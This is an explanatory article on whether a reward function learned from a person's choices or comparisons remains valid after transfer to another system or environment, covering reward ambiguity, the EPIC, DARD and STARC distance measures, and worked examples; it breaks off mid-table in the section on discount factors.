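# Can a learned model of a person's values survive transfer to a different system?

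## Values as a reward function, and what it means for them to transfer

An AI system can build a model of what a person values by observing their choices, asking them to compare options, or talking with them. It can store the model as, for example, a formula that scores outcomes, a neural network that produces such scores, or a written profile. A different system (the receiving system) may later use the model that the first one (the source system) learned, in another place or for another task. Some proposals would let people carry value profiles between AI services. Much of the theory about whether the model still describes the person's values after such a move comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer aims from behaviour.

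A person who always takes the stairs to an upper-floor office may want the exercise, dislike lifts, or find the stairs quicker because the building's lift is slow. A system that observes the person there for a year will see the same behaviour under all three explanations. If the office moves to a building with a fast lift, someone who wants exercise or dislikes lifts will still take the stairs, but someone who only wanted to save time will take the lift. A system that settled on the wrong explanation can therefore make no visible mistakes in the old building and start making them in the new one.

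### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a case as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out the standard version. A state is a situation the person can be in, such as standing in the lobby. An action is something the person can do there. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, so a slow lift and a fast lift have different dynamics. A policy is a rule for which action the person takes in each state, or how likely they are to take each one.

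Values enter through the reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which gives a number to each step from a state $s$, by an action $a$, to a next state $s'$. Higher means more valued. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts: at 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. The worth of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted return,

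$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward for step $t$, counting from zero. It is the average, over everything that chance may bring, of the rewards along the way with later ones shrunk. An optimal policy takes only actions that lead to the highest such return.

Some invented numbers make the stairs case exact. Let one step be a minute, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let arrival at the office be worth 10. The person chooses a whole trip, once, in the lobby. The stairs take two minutes, the slow lift four and the fast lift one. Under a "speed" reward nothing else counts. An "exercise" reward adds 3 for each minute on the stairs, and a "dislike" reward takes away 5 on entering a lift. The returns are then:

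| Reward function | Stairs | Slow lift | Fast lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9.0 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Exercise | 14.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Dislike | 9.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The stairs score higher than the slow lift in every row. The fast lift scores higher than the stairs only under the speed reward.

All of this assumes that a person's values can take the form of a reward function. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Goals can fail to meet them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of environment and task, no reward function of the kind defined above captures the task. For example, if the state does not record what happened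 yesterday, no such function can capture a person's preference for alternating daily between the stairs and the lift. A reward function can capture that preference if someone knows to add yesterday's choice to the state.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's policy, or a set of recorded sequences of states and actions. To keep the search manageable, the learner often assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and looks only for the weights. In one early application described in the survey, researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting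 reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

When inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used to imitate a helicopter operator, it succeeds if the helicopter flies well, whether or not the recovered weights match anything in the operator's mind. Skalse and Abate distinguish this use from using IRL to understand what somebody wants. For imitation, the inferred preferences only need to improve the imitation, but for understanding, they have to be correct. They also have to be correct in a model of a person's values that is meant to guide other systems.

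Inferring values from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how values produce behaviour. Most IRL algorithms use one of three such models, according to Skalse and Abate.

The simplest model, optimality, assumes that the demonstrator always takes a best action, so it cannot account for even one of the mistakes people make.

Boltzmann rationality allows for slips and makes costly ones rarer. Write $Q^{*}(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally ever after. The probability of choosing $a$ is then

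$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a')}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the person favours the better action. With $\beta=1$, a person with the speed reward takes the stairs over the slow lift about 85% of the time, and a person with the dislike reward about 99.9% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ the speed-minded person is down to 54%, close to a coin toss. So if the system knows $\beta$, the occasional trip by lift is evidence. It separates two explanations that the optimality model cannot tell apart in this building.

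The third model, maximum causal entropy, starts from a different objective. The person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number $\alpha$, for keeping choices spread out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_0+\alpha H_0)+\gamma(R_1+\alpha H_1)+\gamma^2(R_2+\alpha H_2)+\cdots\big].$$

Here $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at step $t$, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Boltzmann rationality scores an action as though every later action will be the best one, whereas the entropy model treats later actions as noisy too, and so gives higher scores to plans that leave room for error. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route with connections that is slightly faster if the traveller misses none of them. A traveller with limited attention may sensibly take the direct train, even though an optimal agent may well take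 the connections. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the entropy model the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Even with the correct behavioural model and unlimited data, several reward functions usually fit, a problem known as reward ambiguity.

### Inferring a reward from comparisons

A system can also ask. It shows a person two options, records which one the person prefers, and repeats. The usual way to turn the answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) credits to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952 and describes as the default for training reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers. If option $A$ has score $r(A)$ and option $B$ has score $r(B)$, then

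$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting runs the formula backwards. If a person prefers $A$ in 80 answers out of 100, the best estimate of the lead is $\ln(80/20)$, or about 1.39. For a choice between two actions, this is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ set to 1 and scores in place of returns. Like the other behavioural models, it is an assumption about the person.

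*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the assumption requires. Preferences must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ also prefers $A$ to $C$. A single number must capture everything the person cares about in an option. Only the difference between two scores may matter, and the answers must be independent of one another and of who gives them. The guide also notes that real answers often violate these conditions. The last condition is the most problematic for modelling an individual, because a reward model fitted to many people's pooled answers describes none of them in particular. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) avoids pooling by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons of stretches of behaviour, which produces one reward model per person.

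Because only differences between scores count, the scores have no natural zero, and adding 100 to every score changes no predicted answer. This is harmless while the same system fits the scores and uses them to compare options. But a system that receives the scores would be wrong to interpret a score of 103 by itself as "very good".

### Why a reward should transfer better than a policy

A simple alternative to inferring a reward is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrator's recorded actions without modelling the reasons for them. Russell (1998) introduced the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented the first algorithms for it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They argued for this approach on the grounds that the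 reward function, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable ...", a phrase that Jordan Alexander repeats in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

A reward function should transfer better than a policy because it specifies the aim, whereas a policy specifies only how to act under one set of dynamics. Arora and Doshi, reporting Russell's argument, point out that even a small change in those dynamics, for instance in how reliably actions have their usual effect, can make a policy useless, because the policy contains no information about how to revise it. The reward function still applies after the change, so the receiving system can use it to plan again. The difference is greater in new states. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines the cloned policy as one that repeats the demonstrator's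 choice in states the demonstrator visited and picks an action at random everywhere else. A reward function may need extending to a new state, but the rest of it remains usable.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, notes that a planner can use a learned preference for safety or certain road types to compute a route to a destination the traveller never visited. The review adds that the learned reward transfers only if it captured a stable preference, and not the congestion, local opportunities or sensor errors in the city where the data were collected.

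That condition matters most, because the classical argument compares a policy with the *true* reward, and a receiving system gets only an estimate. Suppose that the person in the stairs case wants exercise and the source system inferred the speed reward. In the new building, a cloned policy of "take the stairs" gives the person the exercise they want, while the inferred reward sends them to the lift. A wrong reward also generalises, so it can prescribe definite but wrong actions in new settings. Recent papers therefore state the old claim more carefully. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) says that researchers believe a reward is the more transferable description, then asks whether a reward recovered by IRL transfers at all. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement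 Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) says that a reward can transfer "in principle".

### Three tests of survival

Testing whether a learned reward function survived transfer means comparing it with the true one, and the comparison has to look at what each function leads an agent to do. Skalse and Abate explain why comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand changes its numbers but not how it ranks policies. And if two reward functions are both close to zero and one is the negative of the other, their numbers hardly differ, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

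The weakest useful test, *same best policy*, is whether two reward functions have the same optimal policies in a given environment. In the old building, any two of the three stairs rewards pass this test.

*Same ranking of policies* is a stricter condition, under which the two reward functions must agree on every comparison between policies, including comparisons between poor ones. Suppose the old building also has a roundabout escalator that takes five minutes to reach the office and is worth 6.6 under both the speed and dislike rewards. The stairs still rank first under both, but the speed reward ranks the slow lift (7.3) above the escalator, while the dislike reward ranks it below (2.3). This disagreement affects the choice only when the stairs are unavailable, such as during repairs. A system using the speed reward would then put a person who hates lifts into one. Receiving systems often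 have to choose among lesser policies, since the best one may be unavailable to them or too hard to find.

The guarantees for a learned reward depend on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate prove that if a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, and the learner assumes the right model, then unlimited data yield a reward that ranks all policies correctly. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, the data can determine the best policies but not, except in special cases, the full ranking, because a perfect demonstrator makes none of the mistakes that would reveal how much the person minds each alternative. Both guarantees apply only to the dynamics and discount factor under which the reward was learned.

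The test closest to practical need is a bound on *regret*, the true value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define it for a whole set of environments at once. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a set of possible dynamics, $R$ the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one, and let $\pi_P(\hat R)$ be the policy that is optimal for $\hat R$ under dynamics $P$. The learned reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to $\mathcal{P}$ if

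$$\max_{\pi}J_P(\pi)-J_P\big(\pi_P(\hat R)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{P},$$

with both values of $J$ computed from the true reward. (Their version adds a regularising term such as entropy to the value, which also makes the optimal policy unique.) Exact transfer is the case $\varepsilon=0$, and they consider it unrealistic for anyone who learns from a finite number of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues use the same yardstick, the worst loss across a set of environments.

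In the building with the fast lift, a person who wants exercise loses 14.7 − 10 = 4.7 if the system uses the speed reward. A person who only wants speed loses 10 − 9 = 1 if the system uses the exercise reward and sends them up the stairs. With $\varepsilon=2$, the speed reward therefore fails as a model of the exerciser, but the exercise reward passes as a model of the hurried person even though it is wrong. The bound must hold for every building in the set, so the exercise reward also fails if we add a tower where the climb takes forty minutes and the lift takes two. There, the system sends the hurried person up the stairs, for a loss of about 8.8 out of a possible 9.

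The regret test tolerates differences that do not matter. Arora and Doshi make the same case against counting the states in which two policies disagree, since one disagreement may be trivial or may ruin the whole task. The regret test has two drawbacks. First, the size of a loss means little without a scale, so Skalse and Abate divide regret by the gap between the best and the worst policy under the true reward. Second, computing regret requires the true reward, which an experimenter has after writing it into a simulation but nobody has for a living person. Any claim that regret is low for a person must therefore rest on theorems and on experiments with simulated demonstrators.

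### What can differ between the two systems

A learned reward can fail these tests because of any of five differences between the source system's situation and the receiving system's:

1. The environment: the same action leads somewhere else, as when the lift becomes fast.
2. The weight given to the future: the receiving system plans with another discount factor.
3. The assumed link between values and choices: the source system's behavioural model does not match how the person actually chooses.
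4. The agent in training: a new agent finds behaviour that scores well on the stored reward and that the source system never met.
5. The concepts: "exercise" or "lift" picks out one set of things in the source system and another in the receiving system.

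## Why the same behaviour fits many different rewards

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses among three options, A, B and C, and always picks A. A reward function assigns each option a number, listed here in that order. The reward (3, 2, 0) fits these choices, and so does (3, 0, 2). A system using either reward will recommend A while it is available. Once A runs out, the system will recommend B under the first reward and C under the second. If the person's real values are (3, 2, 0), a system with the second reward will then recommend the option they like least. Seeing the person pick A more times would not prevent this, because both rewards fit that choice equally well.

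Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) use a version of this example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to criticise the usual check on a learned reward, which is to train an agent on it and look at what the agent does. Here the agent goes to A, so the learned reward passes the check.

A person who sometimes picks a worse option reveals more about their reward than one who always picks the best. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, someone with the reward (3, 2, 0) picks A, B and C about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. Under (3, 0, 2) the percentages for B and C swap, so enough observations will distinguish the two rewards. But (13, 12, 10) predicts the same percentages as (3, 2, 0), and so does (6, 4, 0) if $\beta$ is 0.5. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a single choice, because these three rewards all rank B above C. When choices have later consequences, behaviour leaves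 more of the reward undetermined.

### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

The crudest alternative is a constant reward, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They also mention a degenerate reward that is positive for whatever the person does in each state and zero for everything else. This fits perfectly too, but it is only the cloned policy in another format, so a receiving system would gain nothing from having it as a reward.

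A learner can rule out the constant reward by assuming that an optimal person takes each optimal action some of the time. Under this assumption, someone who never picks B must like it less than A. Skalse and Abate prove that without it, optimal behaviour does not even determine which policies are best.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which, as before, leaves the ranking of policies alone.

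Potential shaping is harder to spot. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Each step now earns a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays a charge for leaving one. Over a path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$, the discounted additions are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\cdots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

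The amount added for entering each intermediate state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, and if the path ends in a final state, the potential there is zero by definition. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the person started, so the policy cannot affect it.

In the stairs case, we can modify the speed reward by giving the landing halfway up a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of zero. The first minute of the climb now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the second earns 10 − 5 = 5. The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.0, the same as before, and the lift's return does not change because the lift never passes the landing. If a system stored this version, it would seem to describe a person who enjoys the first flight of stairs and cares only half as much about arriving, and nothing the person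 does in that building will contradict that description.

Redistribution concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a commuter's bus has a free seat on half of all mornings. A reward of 6 for riding seated and 2 for riding standing gives an average of 4 for boarding. A reward of 0 for sitting and 8 for standing gives the same average. Since the standard behavioural models depend on an action's expected reward, the commuter boards just as often in either case. Formally, two rewards differ by redistribution under dynamics $P$ if, for every state and action,

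$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R'(s,a,S')\big].$$

Outcomes with probability zero add nothing to these averages, so their rewards can take any value. If the bus never breaks down, the system may store either −50 or +50 for a breakdown.

### From reward shaping to a complete answer

Potential shaping comes from reward design, where engineers add intermediate rewards to make learning easier. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 which additions leave the optimal policies unchanged. As Gleave and colleagues report the result, potential shaping does so under all dynamics, provided the discount factor stays the same. Any other addition will replace the optimal policies with entirely different ones for some reward and some dynamics.

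Having many rewards that fit the same behaviour is convenient for a designer, but it makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell addressed this problem in 2000. According to Cao and colleagues, the pair assumed an optimal demonstrator and a reward that depends only on the state, described the class of rewards that fit, and selected the one that most sharply separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. Such a rule produces a single reward, but whatever that reward implies about B and C comes from the rule and not from the person.

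Later work asked how much ambiguity remains when the demonstrator's choices are noisy. Kim and colleagues (2021) gave a partial answer for particular classes of task, and Cao and colleagues generalised some of their results in the same year. Their main theorem concerns a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model. Suppose the system knows the dynamics and the exact probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each choice. Then for *any* function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, exactly one reward produces both that behaviour and those values:

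$$R(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The first term comes from the behaviour. The rest is potential shaping with the potential $-v$, averaged over outcomes, and any $v$ fits the behaviour. In the one-step case with $\alpha=1$, the logarithms of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. These are (3, 2, 0) with 3.35 subtracted from each, so the behaviour determines the gaps between the options but not the overall level, which depends on $v$.

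Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so observing them gives only $n(k-1)$ independent facts. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. Setting $v$ to the same value everywhere amounts to assuming that the person chooses each action only for its immediate reward, an assumption that Cao and colleagues find hidden in many IRL methods. They see the main difficulty as separating what a person enjoys now from what they expect to gain later.

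*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite sets of states and actions to more general spaces, including continuous ones. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the ambiguity again consists of shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy.

Redistribution does not appear in Cao and colleagues' theorem because their reward depends on the state and the action but not on the outcome. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on the outcome as well, so it has to account for redistribution. The problem remains in the simpler form, which uses a single average reward for boarding the bus that is correct only while the chance of a seat stays the same.

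Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then proved the equivalence theorem. *For given dynamics and a given discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can turn into the other through potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, in any combination.*

"All policies" includes those that choose at random, which makes the condition stricter than it may look. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) both rank A first, B second and C third. But a policy that flips a coin between A and C is worth 1.5 under either reward, so it ranks below B under the first and above B under the second. Adding a constant or changing the scale can't turn one reward into the other, so by the theorem they are different rewards. Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they have the same order of options and the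 same relative gaps between them.

### What each kind of data leaves open

How much a system can learn depends on what it observes. The table summarises results from Skalse and colleagues, who assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the person produces that data. A "path" is a complete sequence of states and actions from a possible starting point, and a "fragment" is any finite part of one.

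| What the system observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of paths | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
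| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any distortion that preserves order and zero |
| Comparisons of gambles over paths | As for noisy comparisons of paths, plus positive scaling |

Optimal behaviour narrows down the reward the least. A learner can assign any value to each state, give the optimal actions exactly the reward that produces that value, and give every other action any reward too small to reach it. For example, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) differ only in the rewards for non-optimal actions. Optimal behaviour still settles the full ranking in special cases, such as a single state with two actions, or a single state with three actions where the person uses two interchangeably, since the third must then be the worst.

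Recordings of a person acting optimally contain even less information about their rewards than the table's first row suggests, because the recordings omit the states the person avoids. Rewards in those states could take almost any value, as long as no detour through them would be better than what the person did.

Boltzmann and maximum-entropy behaviour determine the reward up to shaping, redistribution and, if $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is unknown, scale. None of these changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the system learned it, so the behaviour determines the full ranking there.

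Comparisons can distinguish between rewards that fit the same behaviour. Asking the commuter whether they preferred Monday's ride with a seat or Tuesday's without one separates the reward (6, 2) from (0, 8), which years of watching them board would not do. The comparison rows therefore include redistribution only for steps that cannot occur. Fragments are especially informative because a person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens. This fixes the zero point, which scores for complete chatbot answers lack.

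Noisy answers can contain more information about a person's rewards than perfect ones. A person who never errs and prefers A to B and B to C gives the same answers whether the rewards for A, B and C are (3, 2, 0) or (3, 1, 0). If the person errs more often when two options are close, the error rate measures the gap between them. But this works only if the errors follow the Boltzmann formula and the system has many answers to each comparison. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on that exact form of noise, and real people's errors may not follow it.

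Nearly all of this ambiguity is harmless for a system that stays in one environment and only needs the best policy. The exception Skalse and colleagues name is error-free comparisons, which can leave the best policy undetermined when outcomes are uncertain. Combining two kinds of data narrows the possibilities only if each rules out rewards that the other allows, and within one environment most kinds leave similar ambiguities. The ambiguity matters more for a receiving system in a different environment, because a step that was impossible for the source system may be possible there.

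### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Many differences between rewards do not affect behaviour, so a useful measure of the distance between rewards has to ignore them. Three measures from the literature all do this by removing those differences, normalising what remains, and comparing the results.

If a person faces the A, B, C choice again and again, the distance between the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) is 0.65, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking. To calculate it, we subtract each reward's average, which gives (1.33, 0.33, −1.67) and (1.33, −1.67, 0.33). We then divide each result by its length, 2.16 in both cases, and take half the straight-line distance between the scaled vectors. The distance from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 1, 0) is only 0.19, and the distance from (3, 2, 0) to either (6, 4, 0) or (13, 12, 10) is 0.

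**EPIC**, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is the measure that Gleave and colleagues introduced. It replaces each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. A potential that raises the reward for entering $s'$ lowers the average reward for leaving it by a matching amount, so the two effects cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which does not depend on scale.

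Because the EPIC formula does not contain the dynamics, Gleave and colleagues could prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret between optimal policies even in untested environments, as long as the sample covers the transitions those policies would make. But EPIC also needs rewards for steps that cannot happen. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such a step, so its value there is likely to be arbitrary.

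Their alternative, **DARD** (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the environment, so it compares rewards on transitions close to ones that can occur. In one test, they trained agents on two learned rewards in a simulated robot-arm task and scored the agents by the true reward. Agents trained on a reward fitted to numerical labels averaged a return of 82.3, and those trained on a reward fitted to preference comparisons averaged 32.8. Using transitions from random actions, EPIC put the preference-based reward closer to the true one (a distance of 0.165 against 0.182). DARD put the label-based reward closer (0.050 against 0.064).

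In another test, more relevant to transfer, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on every possible step and returned random noise on impossible steps. In a task with bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. They count this against EPIC, which is fair if the dynamics don't change. But if the receiving system's environment allows some of the steps that were impossible in the original, the system would receive that noise as reward, and EPIC's larger distance is a useful warning. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

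**STARC**, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*. These measures remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do so is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its expected return $V^\pi(s)$ from each state, and replace the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

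Averaging each reward over possible outcomes removes differences in how it is distributed among them. Using $V^\pi$ as a potential cancels any shaping already present. Dividing the result by its size removes differences in scale, and an ordinary distance then measures how far apart two rewards still are.

Geometry explains why this distance bounds regret. A policy can be described by how often it makes each possible step, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each of these numbers by the reward for that step and adding the results gives the policy's return. Each policy is then a point, the points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a vector whose direction ranks them. Shaping and redistribution change only the part of the reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return, and scaling changes only the vector's length, so standardising leaves just the direction.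 If two rewards have nearly the same direction, a policy that is better under one cannot be much worse under the other. The worst possible loss grows with the angle between them.

In symbols, suppose $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. Then the loss under $R_1$ from switching to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

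where $U$ is a constant for the environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the worst case, so a small distance is necessary for low regret as well as sufficient. Any other measure with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC's bound, by contrast, grows with the size of the numbers in the reward function. Those numbers can be huge while the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny, and then the bound permits losing everything there was to gain.

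In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Larger environments are harder because the distance has to be estimated from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards as expected, with the shaped copy nearest and the negated reward farthest. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the sample covers few of the possible transitions.

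All three measures need a second reward function to compare with. When the true reward function is unavailable, as it is for any living person, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models produced by different methods or datasets and trusting the largest group of models that agree. This could work for two systems' models of the same person, but if both models rest on the same wrong assumption about how that person chooses, they could agree and still be wrong.

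STARC's stronger guarantee also holds for only one environment at a time, because redistribution depends on the environment's dynamics and shaping depends on the discount factor. The commuter's two rewards are at distance 0 when half the buses have a free seat, but not when every bus has one. The *STARC* paper treats this dependence as a minor limitation, since an evaluator can use the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be applied. An evaluator of a stored model of someone's values would therefore have to repeat the comparison for each new environment, which requires at least samples of how that environment behaves.

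## How a change of environment or time preference breaks a learned reward

The commuter's two rewards stopped agreeing once every bus had a free seat. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the dynamics, however small, can have this effect. Their theorems assume that the source system has unlimited data on the person's behaviour and uses the right one of the three standard behavioural models, but many rewards still fit the data. If the transition probabilities in the receiving system's environment differ for even one action in one state, some of these rewards have different optimal policies there. Some pairs also have a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 1, the distance between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

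This is true whatever behaviour the source system observed. When two rewards are at distance 1 from each other, at least one of them must be at distance about 0.5 or more from what the person values, and the data do not show which one.

A second pair of theorems covers the discount factor. If the receiving system plans with even a slightly different discount factor, the rewards that fit can again have different optimal policies and lie at distance 1. The only exception is an environment where the person's actions don't affect what happens next, so the person never has to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

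### A slippery floor and a firm one

Skalse and Abate illustrate the first result with a grid of squares on which a person can step up, down, left or right. The edges join up, so someone who walks off the right side comes back on the left. The source system observes the person on a slippery floor. A step to the right is equally likely to land on the square to the right, the one above that square, or the one below it. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. The receiving system works on a firm floor, where every step lands on the square the person aims for.

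Here are two rewards that depend only on where a step lands:

| Where the step lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 3 | −3 |
| Diagonally right (up or down) | 0 | 3 |
| Straight left | −3 | 3 |
| Diagonally left (up or down) | 0 | −3 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, aiming right earns an average of (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1 under reward A and (−3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1 under reward B. Under both, aiming left earns −1, and aiming up or down earns 0 because the left and right diagonals cancel. The two rewards therefore predict the same behaviour, including the same mistakes at the same rate.

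On the firm floor, the person never lands on a diagonal, so only the straight steps count. A step to the right now earns 3 under A and −3 under B. If the person's real reward is A and the discount factor is 0.9, walking right forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to them. A system that stored B will walk them left forever, which earns −30 under A, the lowest return of any policy.

### Why a small change is no safer

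The firm floor is a large change, but a slight change does little harm under A or B. Suppose the new floor is almost as slippery as the old one, so that a step goes straight 34% of the time and lands on each diagonal 33% of the time. Aiming right then averages 1.02 under A and 0.96 under B, and a system with either reward will go right.

But A and B are only two of the infinitely many rewards that fit. Take a reward C that gives −199 for landing straight right and 101 for each diagonal on the right, with the signs reversed for the left. On the old floor, aiming right averages (−199 + 101 + 101)/3 = 1, so C fits the person's behaviour as well as A does. On the new floor it averages

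$$0.34\times(-199)+0.66\times 101=-1.$$

Aiming left averages +1. A one-third chance has become a 34% chance, and C now ranks all policies in the opposite order to A.

The general proof does the same for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. It treats the rewards for those outcomes as unknowns. Their average under the old probabilities must equal the value inferred from the behaviour, and their average under the new probabilities must equal any number we choose. Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so these two equations always have a solution. Skalse and Abate call the learned reward "essentially unconstrained" in the new environment wherever its dynamics differ enough from the old ones.

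A smaller change does mean that a reward must contain larger numbers to reverse the ranking. B reverses it on the firm floor with values no larger than 3, while C needs values of about 200 on the slightly altered floor.

The result extends beyond the three behavioural models to any data that depend on the reward only through the expected return of each action, because redistribution does not change those returns. Watching the person walk for longer will therefore never separate A from B and C. Some comparisons fall outside this class. Asking the person whether they would rather land straight right or diagonally right would separate A from the other two, as a question about seats did for the commuter.

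### A different discount factor

Suppose a person can take a job now, worth 1 to them, or first go on a course that leads to a different job. One possible reward gives 0 for the course and 3 for the job after it, which describes someone who doesn't mind the course and gets a good job afterwards. Another gives −4.5 for the course and 8 for the job, which describes someone who hates the course and gets an excellent job.

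| | Return at 0.9 | Return at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
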